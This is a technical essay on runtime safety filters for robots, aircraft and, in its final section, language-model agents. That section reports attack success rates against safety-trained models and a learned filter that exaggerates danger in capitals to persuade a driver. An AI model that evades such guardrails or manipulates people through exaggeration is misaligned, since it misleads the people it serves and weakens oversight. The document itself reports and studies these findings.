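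Many learning algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the return from each action, and change the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. Because 3 m/s and 10 m/s led to the same result, training does not teach the critic to rate 3 m/s higher. Nothing in the reward moves the policy back towards safe proposals, and a small error in the critic can move it further away.

When actions have several components, the filter hides only some of the differences between proposals. If it limits only the speed towards the wall, the learner can still compare different sideways speeds. In a corner, where the filter limits both components, many more proposals lead to the same action.

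### Two ways to train with a filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of including a filter that picks the nearest safe action. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, and the critic rates the proposed action. An accurate critic therefore assigns the same value to all proposals that lead to the same executed action.

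In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the critic rates only executed actions. The learner calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. Lowering the cart's proposed speed from 10 to 9 m/s still gives an executed speed of 2 m/s, so the calculated effect is zero and the proposal doesn't change.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. For one group of algorithms, which use randomised policies and a critic that rates states instead of actions, every training update is also the same. The arrangements differ for deterministic policies. In the first, the critic's inevitable errors may leave some slope for the policy to follow, whereas in the second, the zero effect is exact. In experiments with a deterministic algorithm, the second arrangement did clearly worse on three of four tasks.

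The usual remedy in the first arrangement is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. The table shows the penalty's effect at the largest weight tested, with the filter still in place. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Task | Interventions per episode: no penalty | Interventions per episode: penalty | Return: no penalty | Return: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
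| Balancing a pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
| Stabilising a drone | 194.2 | 45.9 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Steering round obstacles | 83.9 | 97.5 | −34.2 | −48.1 |
| Running a building's battery and heat pump | 17.2 | 0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |

The penalty worked well for the drone, whose most rewarding actions were often safe. In the obstacle task, the shortest route ran along the edge of the safe set, and the penalty made both results worse. In the building, the policy stopped needing corrections but earned less reward.

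Markgraf and colleagues trained an additional critic to predict future corrections in the second arrangement. With either this critic or a simpler penalty on each correction, the second arrangement matched or beat the first on every task with deterministic policies. However, it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

### Rewarding safe proposals

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) aimed to remove the filter from a humanoid robot, which has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own state. They trained the policy with a filter based on a control barrier function and added a safety reward with two parts. The first part is a penalty equal to the amount by which a proposal violates the barrier condition. For the cart, this penalty is 1 for a proposal of 3 m/s and 8 for one of 10 m/s, so the learner can tell the two apart. The second part is a penalty that grows with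 the size of the filter's correction, up to a fixed limit.

The parts were tested separately on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

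Once the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without one. Training with the safety reward alone worked almost as well as training with both the reward and the filter, so most of the safety that remained after removal came from the reward. The filter's main benefits were faster learning and no violations during training. With random disturbances added to the robot's motion, training with both had a slightly larger advantage, at 91.7% against 87.6%.

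Yang and colleagues then ran the combined method on a Unitree G1 humanoid without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles when commanded to walk into them, and climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, where a policy trained without the method stumbled. These demonstrations show that removal can work on a complicated machine, but Yang and colleagues did not report a failure rate for them. In the simulation, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

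### Copying the filter into the policy

The strongest case for removing the filter comes from teams of robots. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, a central filter checks the whole team's actions. As the team grew from three robots to twenty, the number of pairs that could collide rose from 3 to 190, and the filter's computing time rose from 0.3 ms to 16.9 ms, about a third of the 50 ms between control steps. The filter also needed every robot's state and proposed action before it could start. The learned policy took 0.6 ms per robot for any team size and used only what each robot could sense nearby.

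The researchers trained three simulated robots with the filter and the standard algorithm SAC. Once they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes, partly because of action aliasing and partly because the filter had prevented near-collisions, so the training data also contained few examples of how to get out of one.

Their remedy addresses each cause separately. To deal with aliasing, the policy learns only from executed actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends training the critic on executed actions, so that it does not assign the value of a safe result to an unsafe proposal. But SAC would still use the critic's estimates for proposals that no robot had carried out. The researchers instead used implicit Q-learning, which uses the critic's estimates only for executed actions and trains the policy to imitate the better ones.

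A computer generates the missing states. Each update uses 256 arrangements of robots. In about 40% of them, robots are within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or another robot and moving towards it. The rest are recorded states, half of them with random changes. A simple controller proposes an action towards the goal, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to copy the corrected action, a process called distillation. No robot has to carry out these actions, so training causes no collisions.

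The next table shows the percentage of episodes with a collision after removing the filter, for robots that control their acceleration. All the policies trained with three robots and four obstacles, and the last column shows their results on a larger team without retraining.

| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
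| SAC and distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% |

Learning from executed actions greatly reduced collisions in the familiar setting but gave no protection in a crowd, where distillation was necessary. Distillation alone was the safest method with 16 robots, but 92.6% of robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% for the full method.

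### How copying errors limit collisions

The barrier condition from earlier requires dh/dt ≥ −c h, where h is the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin. Let ν be the amount by which the policy's action falls short of this condition. For an obstacle, if the filter's action satisfies the condition, ν is at most the difference between the policy's action and the filter's, so it is zero when the policy copies the filter exactly.

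For robots that control their velocity directly, each control step of length Δt then satisfies

h(next) ≥ (1 − cΔt) h(now) − Δt ν.

The effect of errors is limited. As a robot moves deeper into the margin, h becomes more negative and the condition requires the robot to retreat faster, which eventually offsets the error. If ν never exceeds some value, h never falls below minus that value divided by c. In the experiments, c was 3 per second and the margin around obstacles was 0.075 metres. A constant error of 0.15 m/s would therefore use up at most 0.05 metres of the margin, and an error below 0.225 m/s could never cause a collision with an obstacle.

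Training keeps the average error small, but individual errors can still be large. The researchers therefore also show that the probability of a collision with a given obstacle at any one step is at most K times the average of ν², divided by (c × margin)². K measures how much more often the robots visit any kind of state than the training sampled it. If the robots often enter states that training rarely covered, K is large and the bound is weak.

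Even with good coverage, the bound is loose. One policy had a root-mean-square error of 0.05 m/s. With K = 1, this gives a bound of about 5% per step, which is uninformative over an episode of up to 1,000 steps. The policy collided in 0.7% of episodes. The copying error was more useful for comparing policies. Across 21 policies, its rank correlation with the collision rate was 0.86. For robots that control their acceleration, a similar bound can use up most of the margin, so the researchers relied on tests.

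### Collision rates with and without distillation

The researchers compared their full method with CBF-RL, which they adapted to teams. The table gives the percentage of episodes that had a collision when no filter was running.

| Robots and obstacles | Robots observe | Velocity control: distillation | Velocity control: CBF-RL | Acceleration control: distillation | Acceleration control: CBF-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
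| 1 and 4 | everything | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1 and 4 | nearby objects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 3 and 2 | everything | 0 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 23.7 |
| 3 and 2 | nearby objects | 0 | 5.7 | 0 | 22.7 |
| 3 and 4 | everything | 7.3 | 20.7 | 8.3 | 67.3 |
| 3 and 4 | nearby objects | 0 | 4.7 | 0 | 44.0 |

Distilled policies that sensed only nearby objects had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Those that observed everything sometimes entered the safety margin in a narrow gap between obstacles, where the policies with local sensing waited.

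With three robots and four obstacles, CBF-RL reached at most 12% of its goals, and it did no better with its filter still on. Its reward penalises approaching an obstacle too fast, and in a crowded crossing every route approaches one. But the researchers replaced CBF-RL's original learning algorithm with SAC and tried only three weights for the safety reward, so better tuning might improve the result.

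The distilled policies trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight. With random starts and goals, they collided in fewer than 1% of episodes with sixteen robots and in 3.3% with twenty.

On real drones, 17 of 18 flights ended without contact. In the other flight, the obstacles stood in a tight row, and the policy steered two drones into each other in the central opening. The filter could probably have stayed on, because a joint filter for three drones takes only about 0.3 ms and one computer already had all their positions.

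### What is lost with the filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) keeps the filter active after training as well, and stresses the clear boundary between the filter and the learner. If a policy has instead learned to do the filter's job itself, there is no such boundary, so engineers can't check safety separately and have to test the whole network.

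In the distillation study, testing only in the training setting would have led a designer to choose the more dangerous policy. Cutting distillation's weight to a fifth of its usual value raised the share of goals reached in that setting from 93.4% to 97.9%, still without a collision. With 16 robots, however, collisions rose from 7.0% to 36.0%.

The designer can use the original filter to train policies for new tasks, but each policy needs its own distillation and tests. Changing the failure set, such as by widening the margin around people, requires retraining the policy, whereas a barrier filter might need only a new setting. In an unfamiliar state, a filter with a correct model can still calculate a safe action, while the policy has to generalise from its training.

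### When removal could be justified

A designer first needs a reason to remove the filter, such as computing time that grows with the size of the team. The designer can then run the trained policy with the filter on and count how often the filter corrects it. If a deterministic policy needs no corrections during a run, removing the filter would not have changed that run. The test should include crowded and unusual states, because a policy that needs no corrections on familiar routes may need many elsewhere.

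The number of tests also limits what a designer can conclude. If the robots complete 1,800 independent episodes without a collision, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below about 1 in 600. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, the designer would need about 300,000 episodes without a collision, drawn from the conditions the robots will meet in use.

A designer may be able to keep some protection. In the distillation study, each robot can calculate its own share of the barrier violation from what it senses, without solving the team's joint problem. The researchers plan to use this calculation to find states that need more distillation. It could also trigger braking, so that a simple filter on each robot would replace the computationally demanding joint filter.

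## Can the safe set be found accurately enough?

A perfect filter needs the exact safe set, and a calculated safe set can be wrong in two directions. If it includes a doomed state, the filter is unsafe, and even one such state may be enough to cause a failure. For example, the car on the row of cells is certain to crash from (2, 3), where it has two free cells ahead and a speed of 3. If the learned safety value for that state were wrongly in the safe range, the filter would let the car accelerate into it from (5, 2), and a task policy rewarded for speed would probably learn to do so.

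If the calculated set leaves out safe states, the filter is too restrictive. This usually only lowers reward, but it can also leave no allowed action. From (1, 2), the car's one safe option is to brake, which takes it to (0, 1). If the value at (0, 1) wrongly marked that state as unsafe, the filter would reject all three speeds, and the car would stay safe only if the fallback was to brake.

### Systems too large for a grid

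Grid computation gives the most trustworthy safe sets, but it becomes impractical at about six state variables. The model of an F-16 fighter in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) has eight: three angles, two horizontal coordinates, altitude, roll rate and load factor (the g-force on the aircraft). With 100 grid points per variable, a computer would have to store 10¹⁶ values, or 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Ten points per variable would need only 100 million values, but if the aircraft had to stay within a 4,000-foot band of altitude, neighbouring points would be more than 400 feet apart.

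A coarse grid can make the safe set look too large or too small, because the set's edge may lie anywhere between two grid points. If the designer knows how much the safety value can change between neighbouring points, subtracting that amount from every value ensures that any grid error makes the set look too small. The designer can also drop variables. For flight with level wings, Singletary and colleagues give a model with only altitude, pitch and load factor, which would fit easily on a grid. The resulting safe set would be valid only while the wings stayed level, so dropping the other variables would make the computation easier but the model less accurate.

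### Errors in learned safety values

Neural networks can handle far more variables than a grid, and researchers can measure the networks' errors on a system small enough for both methods. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car drives at a constant speed and must steer around a round obstacle. One network received the car's position and heading, and another its heading and a camera image. The table compares both networks with a grid solution. The last column shows how often the learned safety policy avoided the obstacle from 250 starting states where the grid solution always could.

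| Input to the network | Doomed states rated safe | Safe states rated doomed | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and heading | 5.0% | 1.0% | 246 of 250 |
| Image and heading | 1.4% | 2.7% | 240 of 250 |

The image network recognised danger better, yet its safety policy crashed more often. A filter can therefore fail either because the monitor misses a danger or because the fallback cannot carry out an escape that is possible. The percentages also weight all states equally, whereas a fast task policy spends much of its time near the edge of the safe set, where errors matter most. In the Safety Gymnasium tests, the filter that relied on a learned value did not prevent every violation.

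Hand-designed barrier functions can be wrong too. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) argues that many published barrier guarantees are circular. The theorem behind them requires that, at every state in the claimed safe set, some action within the machine's real limits satisfies the barrier condition. A designer who assumes this without checking has assumed that a safe controller exists, which is what the guarantee was meant to show. Where no such action exists, the filter's optimisation problem has no solution and the guarantee does not apply.

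### Learning failures from images

A designer can express "do not hit the wall" as a distance, but cannot do the same for "do not spill the sweets". Nakamura and colleagues developed latent safety filters for failures like spilling. They train a network called a world model on recordings of the robot. It compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. People label the recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier learns a safety margin from the labels. An algorithm then solves the discounted safety Bellman equation using runs predicted by the world model, so the robot does not have to cause any more failures.

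In simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not topple. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised successes from 64% to 80%. A comparison filter, which estimated the probability of failure, had a 28% failure rate. A stricter threshold lowered that rate to 22% but left 70% of the runs unfinished.

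Nakamura and colleagues then had a real robot arm lift an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. One task policy, which had learned bad habits from demonstrations with a sealed bag, spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single Skittle. The filter did not hinder a well-trained task policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 lifts with or without it.

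The same filter still worked with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which were stiffer and held sweets of different weights. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. The researchers suspect that the image encoder represented the M&M's as similar to Skittles, but the part of the world model that predicts motion had never learned how such a bag behaves.

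### When the world model is wrong

Whether the estimated safe set is too large or too small depends on what the training data lack. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on data from a car that never turned right. The resulting filter was too cautious because it classified states as unrecoverable if only a right turn could save the car.

Failures missing from the training data have the opposite effect. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a car had to avoid two regions, but the training data never showed it entering one of the two. For a drive into that region, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. Under a safety value learned from such predictions, driving toward the region counts as safe.

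Seo and colleagues therefore count unfamiliar predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the networks disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, they add the predicted state to the failure set. They tested this on a car, using training data that contained no failures.

| Disagreement threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
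|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated on held-out data | 93% | 95% |
| 0.3 higher | 98% | 43% |

A slightly too strict threshold allowed somewhat less freedom, but one that was too loose by the same amount missed more than half of the unsafe states. In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter also left more runs unfinished, 8% compared with 1% for the ordinary filter.

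Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model without a slippery patch, then added one that raised the car's speed by half. The networks' predictions barely differed, and the existing filters did not prevent the car from colliding. A car that turns at 1.25 radians per second follows a circle of radius 0.8 metres at 1 m/s but 1.2 metres at 1.5 m/s, so a filter that uses the lower speed starts the turn too late.

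Cao and Bansal measure the model's error directly. After each step, their filter compares the latent state the model predicted with the one inferred from the new image. Recent errors determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius. On the slippery patch, the errors grew, the filter became more conservative, and the car turned away in time. Their theorem bounds how often the error exceeds the radius during a run, but not the probability of a crash. The filter can also respond only after it observes an error, so a patch right beside the obstacle might leave too little time.

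A model that predicts well on average can still miss a hazard. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, gives the example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's position, the model may predict a clear path, and the planner may choose it.

### Information the filter never receives

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) points out that latent filters assume the latent state contains whatever is needed to recognise a failure. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested a case where this assumption was false. A simulated ball had to roll through a maze without touching the walls or a block whose position changed from run to run. The block was visible in the camera images, but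 the ordinary world model discarded it when compressing the images.

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs that differed in where they used the safety labels. They set each filter to accept about 2% of hazards, meaning actions that would lead to a collision even if the ball braked afterwards.

| Use of the safety labels | Hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused |
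|---|---|---|---|
| To train a classifier on the finished world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| To train the world model as well | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| To train a separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Missing information made the first two filters both less safe around the block and more cautious overall. The researchers also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, since a classifier can't recover information that the encoder has discarded. The separate encoder's filter got both scenes right in 86% of pairs. Using a separate network for safety helped in this maze, but the result comes from a single environment and world model.

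### Overriding a capable drone policy

Sensors can also give false readings. In cities, buildings reflect and block satellite navigation signals, and attackers can fake them. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones per episode on crossing and merging routes. A learned policy slowed each drone, held its speed or accelerated it to keep it at least 100 metres from the others. Near-collisions, in which two drones came closer than that, were rare when the reported positions were accurate. A simulated adversary then shifted the reported positions by up to 60 metres in each coordinate, and speeds by up to 2 m/s, to make dangerous encounters look harmless.

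They compared two filters that both estimated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reports and an assumed error limit. The action filter calculated a barrier value from distance and closing speed, predicted it one second ahead for each of the three actions, and overrode any action that would lower it by more than 20%. The observation filter gave the policy the worst-case positions and speeds and did not change its actions.

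The action filter made no measurable difference. With the observation filter, near-collisions fell from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, and the average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres. But when the positions were accurate, the filter raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode.

Zongo and Wei attribute the action filter's failure to the one-second horizon. The policy had learned to resolve encounters over many steps, and the overrides interrupted these sequences. For example, suppose a drone speeds up to clear a crossing before another arrives. This raises the closing speed at first, so a one-step barrier may make the drone slow down, and both drones then reach the crossing together. When the researchers gave closing speed the greatest weight in the barrier, the drones had more near-collisions than with no filter. A lack of options does not explain the filter's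 failure, because an action that satisfied the barrier condition almost always existed.

The study is weaker evidence against overriding in general. With the action filter, the policy still received false positions, so the comparison changed both the policy's observations and what determined the final action. A designer could correct the observations and then filter the actions. The researchers used a hand-designed barrier and did not test a filter based on a computed safe set. They also note that only action filtering can provide a formal guarantee that does not depend on the policy.

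A simple safety layer that applies a cautious rule only to the next second can replace a capable task policy's good plan with a worse one. The layer should check a complete escape manoeuvre and, when it intervenes, finish that manoeuvre. The F-16's ground collision system is simple because it has only one recovery manoeuvre, but it checks the whole manoeuvre.

### Harms missing from the failure set

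Even an exact safe set protects only against the failures the designer specified. If the designer leaves out a harm, the filter will allow it, as with the humanoid that fell over to avoid a person and the runaway state variables that Choi and colleagues describe. If the failure set is too broad, the filter becomes too cautious. If Nakamura and colleagues had counted any contact with the red blocks as a failure, the arm might have been unable to reach the green one.

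Labelled images have the same weakness, because people can label only the harm they can see. A mug with a hairline crack may look safe. Nakamura and colleagues also had to recompute the safety value for every new kind of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training one filter on many possible failures, each specified by an example image. An operator can then show the robot a picture of something to avoid, but still has to think of the harm first. A similarity threshold determines how closely a situation must resemble the picture to count as a failure, so a poorly set threshold can again make the filter too lax or too strict.

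### Why a checked backup manoeuvre can be sound

A learned value predicts that some escape exists, whereas model predictive shielding simulates a particular escape and checks each step. As with the braking robot, the machine stays safe because it can still carry out its backup manoeuvre after any allowed action.

Mootz and colleagues give a short proof for a manoeuvre that avoids failure for H steps and ends in a terminal set. After the first step, the rest of the manoeuvre is still safe, and the backup policy can extend it by one step inside the terminal set.

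Because this argument does not use a learned value, a badly trained backup policy makes the filter more cautious but not unsafe. The proof does need several other things to be right:

- The designer must know a terminal set, such as a robot at rest in free space. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designer needs a manoeuvre such as a level turn.
- The simulator must predict the machine's motion correctly, or allow for the largest error it can make.
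- The filter must start the simulation from the machine's true state.
- The failure set must include the harm.

In the row of cells, the car can stop in time from (3, 3) on a dry road. If ice makes it slide one extra cell whenever it moves, the first braking step uses all three free cells and the second causes a crash. An unfaithful simulator that leaves out the ice would wrongly classify (3, 3) as safe every time.

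The proof did not fully apply to Mootz and colleagues' own filter, because simulating the ball's braking requires the block's exact position, which the camera does not supply directly. They instead simulated braking offline to label the training data and trained a classifier to predict the result. Braking was still a sound fallback, but the classifier could accept a hazard, so the guarantee weakened from certainty to a miss rate of at most 2%.

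### Flight tests on the VISTA F-16

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a filter of this type on VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out flight software. They describe this as the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. They ran 14 scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits.

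The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The filter, called Guardrails, repeatedly simulated this turn and calculated a safety number h, which is the smaller of two quantities: the lowest margin during the turn, and a measure of whether the aircraft completes it. It then mixed the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup a weight of

λ = e^(−βh),

where the constant β sets how early the filter takes over. At the edge of the safe set, h is 0 and the backup has full control. With λ at 0.25, a pilot who asked for 0.5 g while the backup asked for 2 g would get 0.875 g. The filter therefore changes some safe commands, unlike a perfect filter, but the transition is gradual.

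| Limit | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | 0.2 to 4 g | Brief overshoots of a fraction of a g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Never exceeded |
| Geofence, a boundary in the air | A straight line on the map | Never crossed |

The pilots also tested the limits together. In one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to violate the geofence, altitude floor and load limit, and the filter enforced the geofence and altitude floor throughout. When the pilot turned away from a boundary, the filter quickly returned control.

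The difficulties closely match the sources of error discussed above. The load factor overshot because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than those in the model. This error was unsafe, but a small extra margin could have prevented it. The filter was too cautious about the altitude floor and began to act well before the aircraft reached it. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The researchers could have reduced this by taking more authority from the pilot near the limit, but they chose not to.

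In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and on angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Their model treats the angle of attack as zero and has no equation for airspeed, so a limit on either variable would probably require a larger model.

The tests show that a simulated backup manoeuvre can protect a fast, complicated aircraft whose safe set would not fit on a grid. But there were too few tests to rule out rare failures. Even if the 14 scenarios were independent, 14 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in five. Singletary runs a company that develops safety software of this kind, so tests by another group would be valuable.

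### How good is good enough?

A filter can avoid accepting any hazard by refusing every action, so an evaluation has to measure both accepted hazards and refused safe actions. Mootz and colleagues fixed the rate of accepted hazards and compared how many safe actions each filter refused. They took one hazard from each of 598 recorded episodes, ranked the hazards by the filter's danger score, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. A new hazard drawn in the same way then has at most a 2% chance of being accepted. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the method would need at least 9,999 recorded hazards.

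The acceptable miss rate depends on the use. A rate of 2% could be fine for a robot that might spill a few sweets, but a warehouse robot that might cause a collision could need a much lower one. Suppose its task policy proposes five unsafe actions an hour, and the operator will accept one collision in 10,000 hours. The filter may then miss at most one unsafe action in 50,000. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test the filter on about 150,000 independent unsafe actions without a miss. They could generate that many only in simulation, so they would also have to show that the simulator matches the robot.

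Engineers should report how often a filter accepts each type of hazard, because the rate for one type can be much higher than the overall rate. The first filter in the maze accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those that the block caused. Engineers also need to test the safety policy separately, by starting the machine in states that the filter classifies as barely safe and counting how often the policy fails. They can check the model by comparing predicted and measured stopping distances with the heaviest load and on the most slippery floor. They can check the sensors by measuring whether position errors stay within the assumed limit where the machine will work. Logging every incident, including those that broke no stated limit, is the best way to find harms missing from the failure set.

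Finally, engineers should test the whole system on its task. In the maze, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals without a filter, but the ball touched a wall at the end of 37% of all episodes and the block at the end of 11%. With the separate safety encoder, the planner still reached 72% of goals, while wall contacts fell to 6% and block contacts to 1%. The other two filters, which refused about twice as many safe actions in the recorded data, cut the share of goals reached to 39% and 32%.

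These measurements may not carry over to a new task policy. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, and they acknowledge that a planner's proposals may differ. Unlike a filter with an exact safe set, an approximate filter needs a new test when the task policy changes, because the new policy may propose the actions that the filter wrongly accepts. The safety-first design can still reuse the filter, but it loses part of the advantage of checking safety only once.

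## Does the split work for language models and software agents?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It acts as an agent when software carries out commands in that text, such as deleting a file or buying a product. To put a safety filter around an agent, a designer has to decide what counts as a state, an action and a failure, and what the filter should do in an emergency.

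### What the terms mean for a language model

Three recent systems make these choices differently. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReGuard, a filter that evaluates an agent's text by its later consequences. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a filter for the commands that an agent sends to software tools. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, which adjusts the numbers inside a model while it writes.

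| Element | ReGuard | Tool-call filter | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The model's encoding of recent observations and actions | A few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent may write files | The hidden state, a list of numbers at one layer of the network |
| Action | A piece of text | A type of tool call | A change to the hidden state |
| Failure set | Outcomes such as a crash or an overspent budget | Irreversible harmful calls | Hidden states that a classifier rates as unsafe |
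| Fallback | A learned recovery policy | Stopping and handing control to a person | The smallest change that meets a barrier condition |

The failure set is usually the hardest of these to supply. A program can check whether a car has crashed or a shopping cart exceeds its budget, but it cannot measure the harm a page of medical advice will do, because that depends on who reads it and what they do next. Designers of text filters therefore tend to rely on labels for the text itself.

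A fallback is easier to find for plain text than for an agent. A model can stop in the middle of almost any answer, so few unfinished answers are bound to end in failure, and a filter gains little by predicting how an answer will continue. An agent's earlier actions, however, can make a failure unavoidable.

### Safety in the weights or in a separate layer

Developers commonly use the single-policy design, training one network both to help users and to refuse dangerous requests. Models trained this way can still give harmful answers when attacked. Tran and colleagues tested four such models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Standard attacks drew harmful answers in 6% to 51% of attempts, and an attack that adapts to its target succeeded in 62% to 74%.

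A separate layer can screen the outputs of many models, but most such layers only detect danger. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, labels text as safe or unsafe, and the system refuses to continue if the text is unsafe. In safety-filter terms, it is a monitor whose only fallback is to stop. Pandya and colleagues object that refusing to steer a car speeding towards an obstacle causes the crash.

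### Learning to recover instead of refusing

Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In training, the model reads a text description of a simulated world and produces an action, and the simulator returns the resulting safety margin. The model learns a safety value for each possible next token using the discounted safety Bellman equation. ReGuard leaves the agent's action unchanged when its safety value is positive. Otherwise it writes a replacement, combining the safety values with the original model's token preferences so that the text stays readable.

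In the first test, the agent steered a simulated car past obstacles by answering multiple-choice questions. The table shows how each policy performed when it controlled the car throughout.

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the car's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained on the exact-state policy's verdicts on single actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
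| Trained on a language model's verdicts on single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The second and fourth policies differed only in which judge evaluated their actions. A policy trained on verdicts about single actions can therefore learn to recover, but only if the judge's verdicts already account for where those actions lead.

ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its recovery policy. The monitor recognised only 56% of the actions from which that policy would have failed to recover. Pandya and colleagues describe their driving algorithm as reach-avoid learning, whose objective normally includes reaching a target. If theirs did, the safety policy had some task information, which would help to explain how it reached the goal so often.

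They then put the same ReGuard filter around three Llama models of different sizes, without retraining it for each. With all three, the car reached its goal safely more often than with a classifier modelled on Llama Guard. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever the classifier refused. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because the classifier had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often raised an alarm too late for the car to recover.

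The second test used a shopping agent that could remove up to five items from a cart before checkout and had to bring the total within a $50 budget. Suppose the items cost $40, $35, $30, $30, $30, $25 and $20. Removing the five most expensive leaves $45. If the agent removes the $20 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is $55, so a step that seemed to help has made failure certain. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did the much larger GPT-4o, while the untrained 1-billion-parameter model succeeded with five. With so few carts, the difference could be due to chance.

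In the third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. ReGuard received the correct steering action, so its task was to persuade the driver. Its advice raised safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2% with an ordinary driver, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with one who followed only urgent advice. For the second driver, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write its instructions in capitals. A failure set made up of collisions would not stop such a filter from exaggerating.

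Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many software tasks lack. The method also handles only the failure set it was trained on.

### Certificates for tool-using agents

In the maze, changing the task policy meant retesting an approximate filter. Retesting would be a serious burden with language models, because companies replace them every few months. Baheri and Wei therefore compute a limit on risk that holds for any model behind the filter.

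The paper's main example is an agent that manages files. Four yes-or-no facts replace its transcript and make up its state: whether it is in a protected directory, whether it may write files, whether it has confirmation for a change, and whether it has issued a destructive call. Its actions are reading, changing permissions, writing, deleting, sending and HALT, which ends the task. Logs of earlier runs show how often each action in each state led to each next state.

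These frequencies are only estimates, so the calculation allows for error. For n observations, k possible next states, R pairs of state and action, and a permitted error probability δ, the true probabilities lie within a total distance of

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2)R / δ ) )

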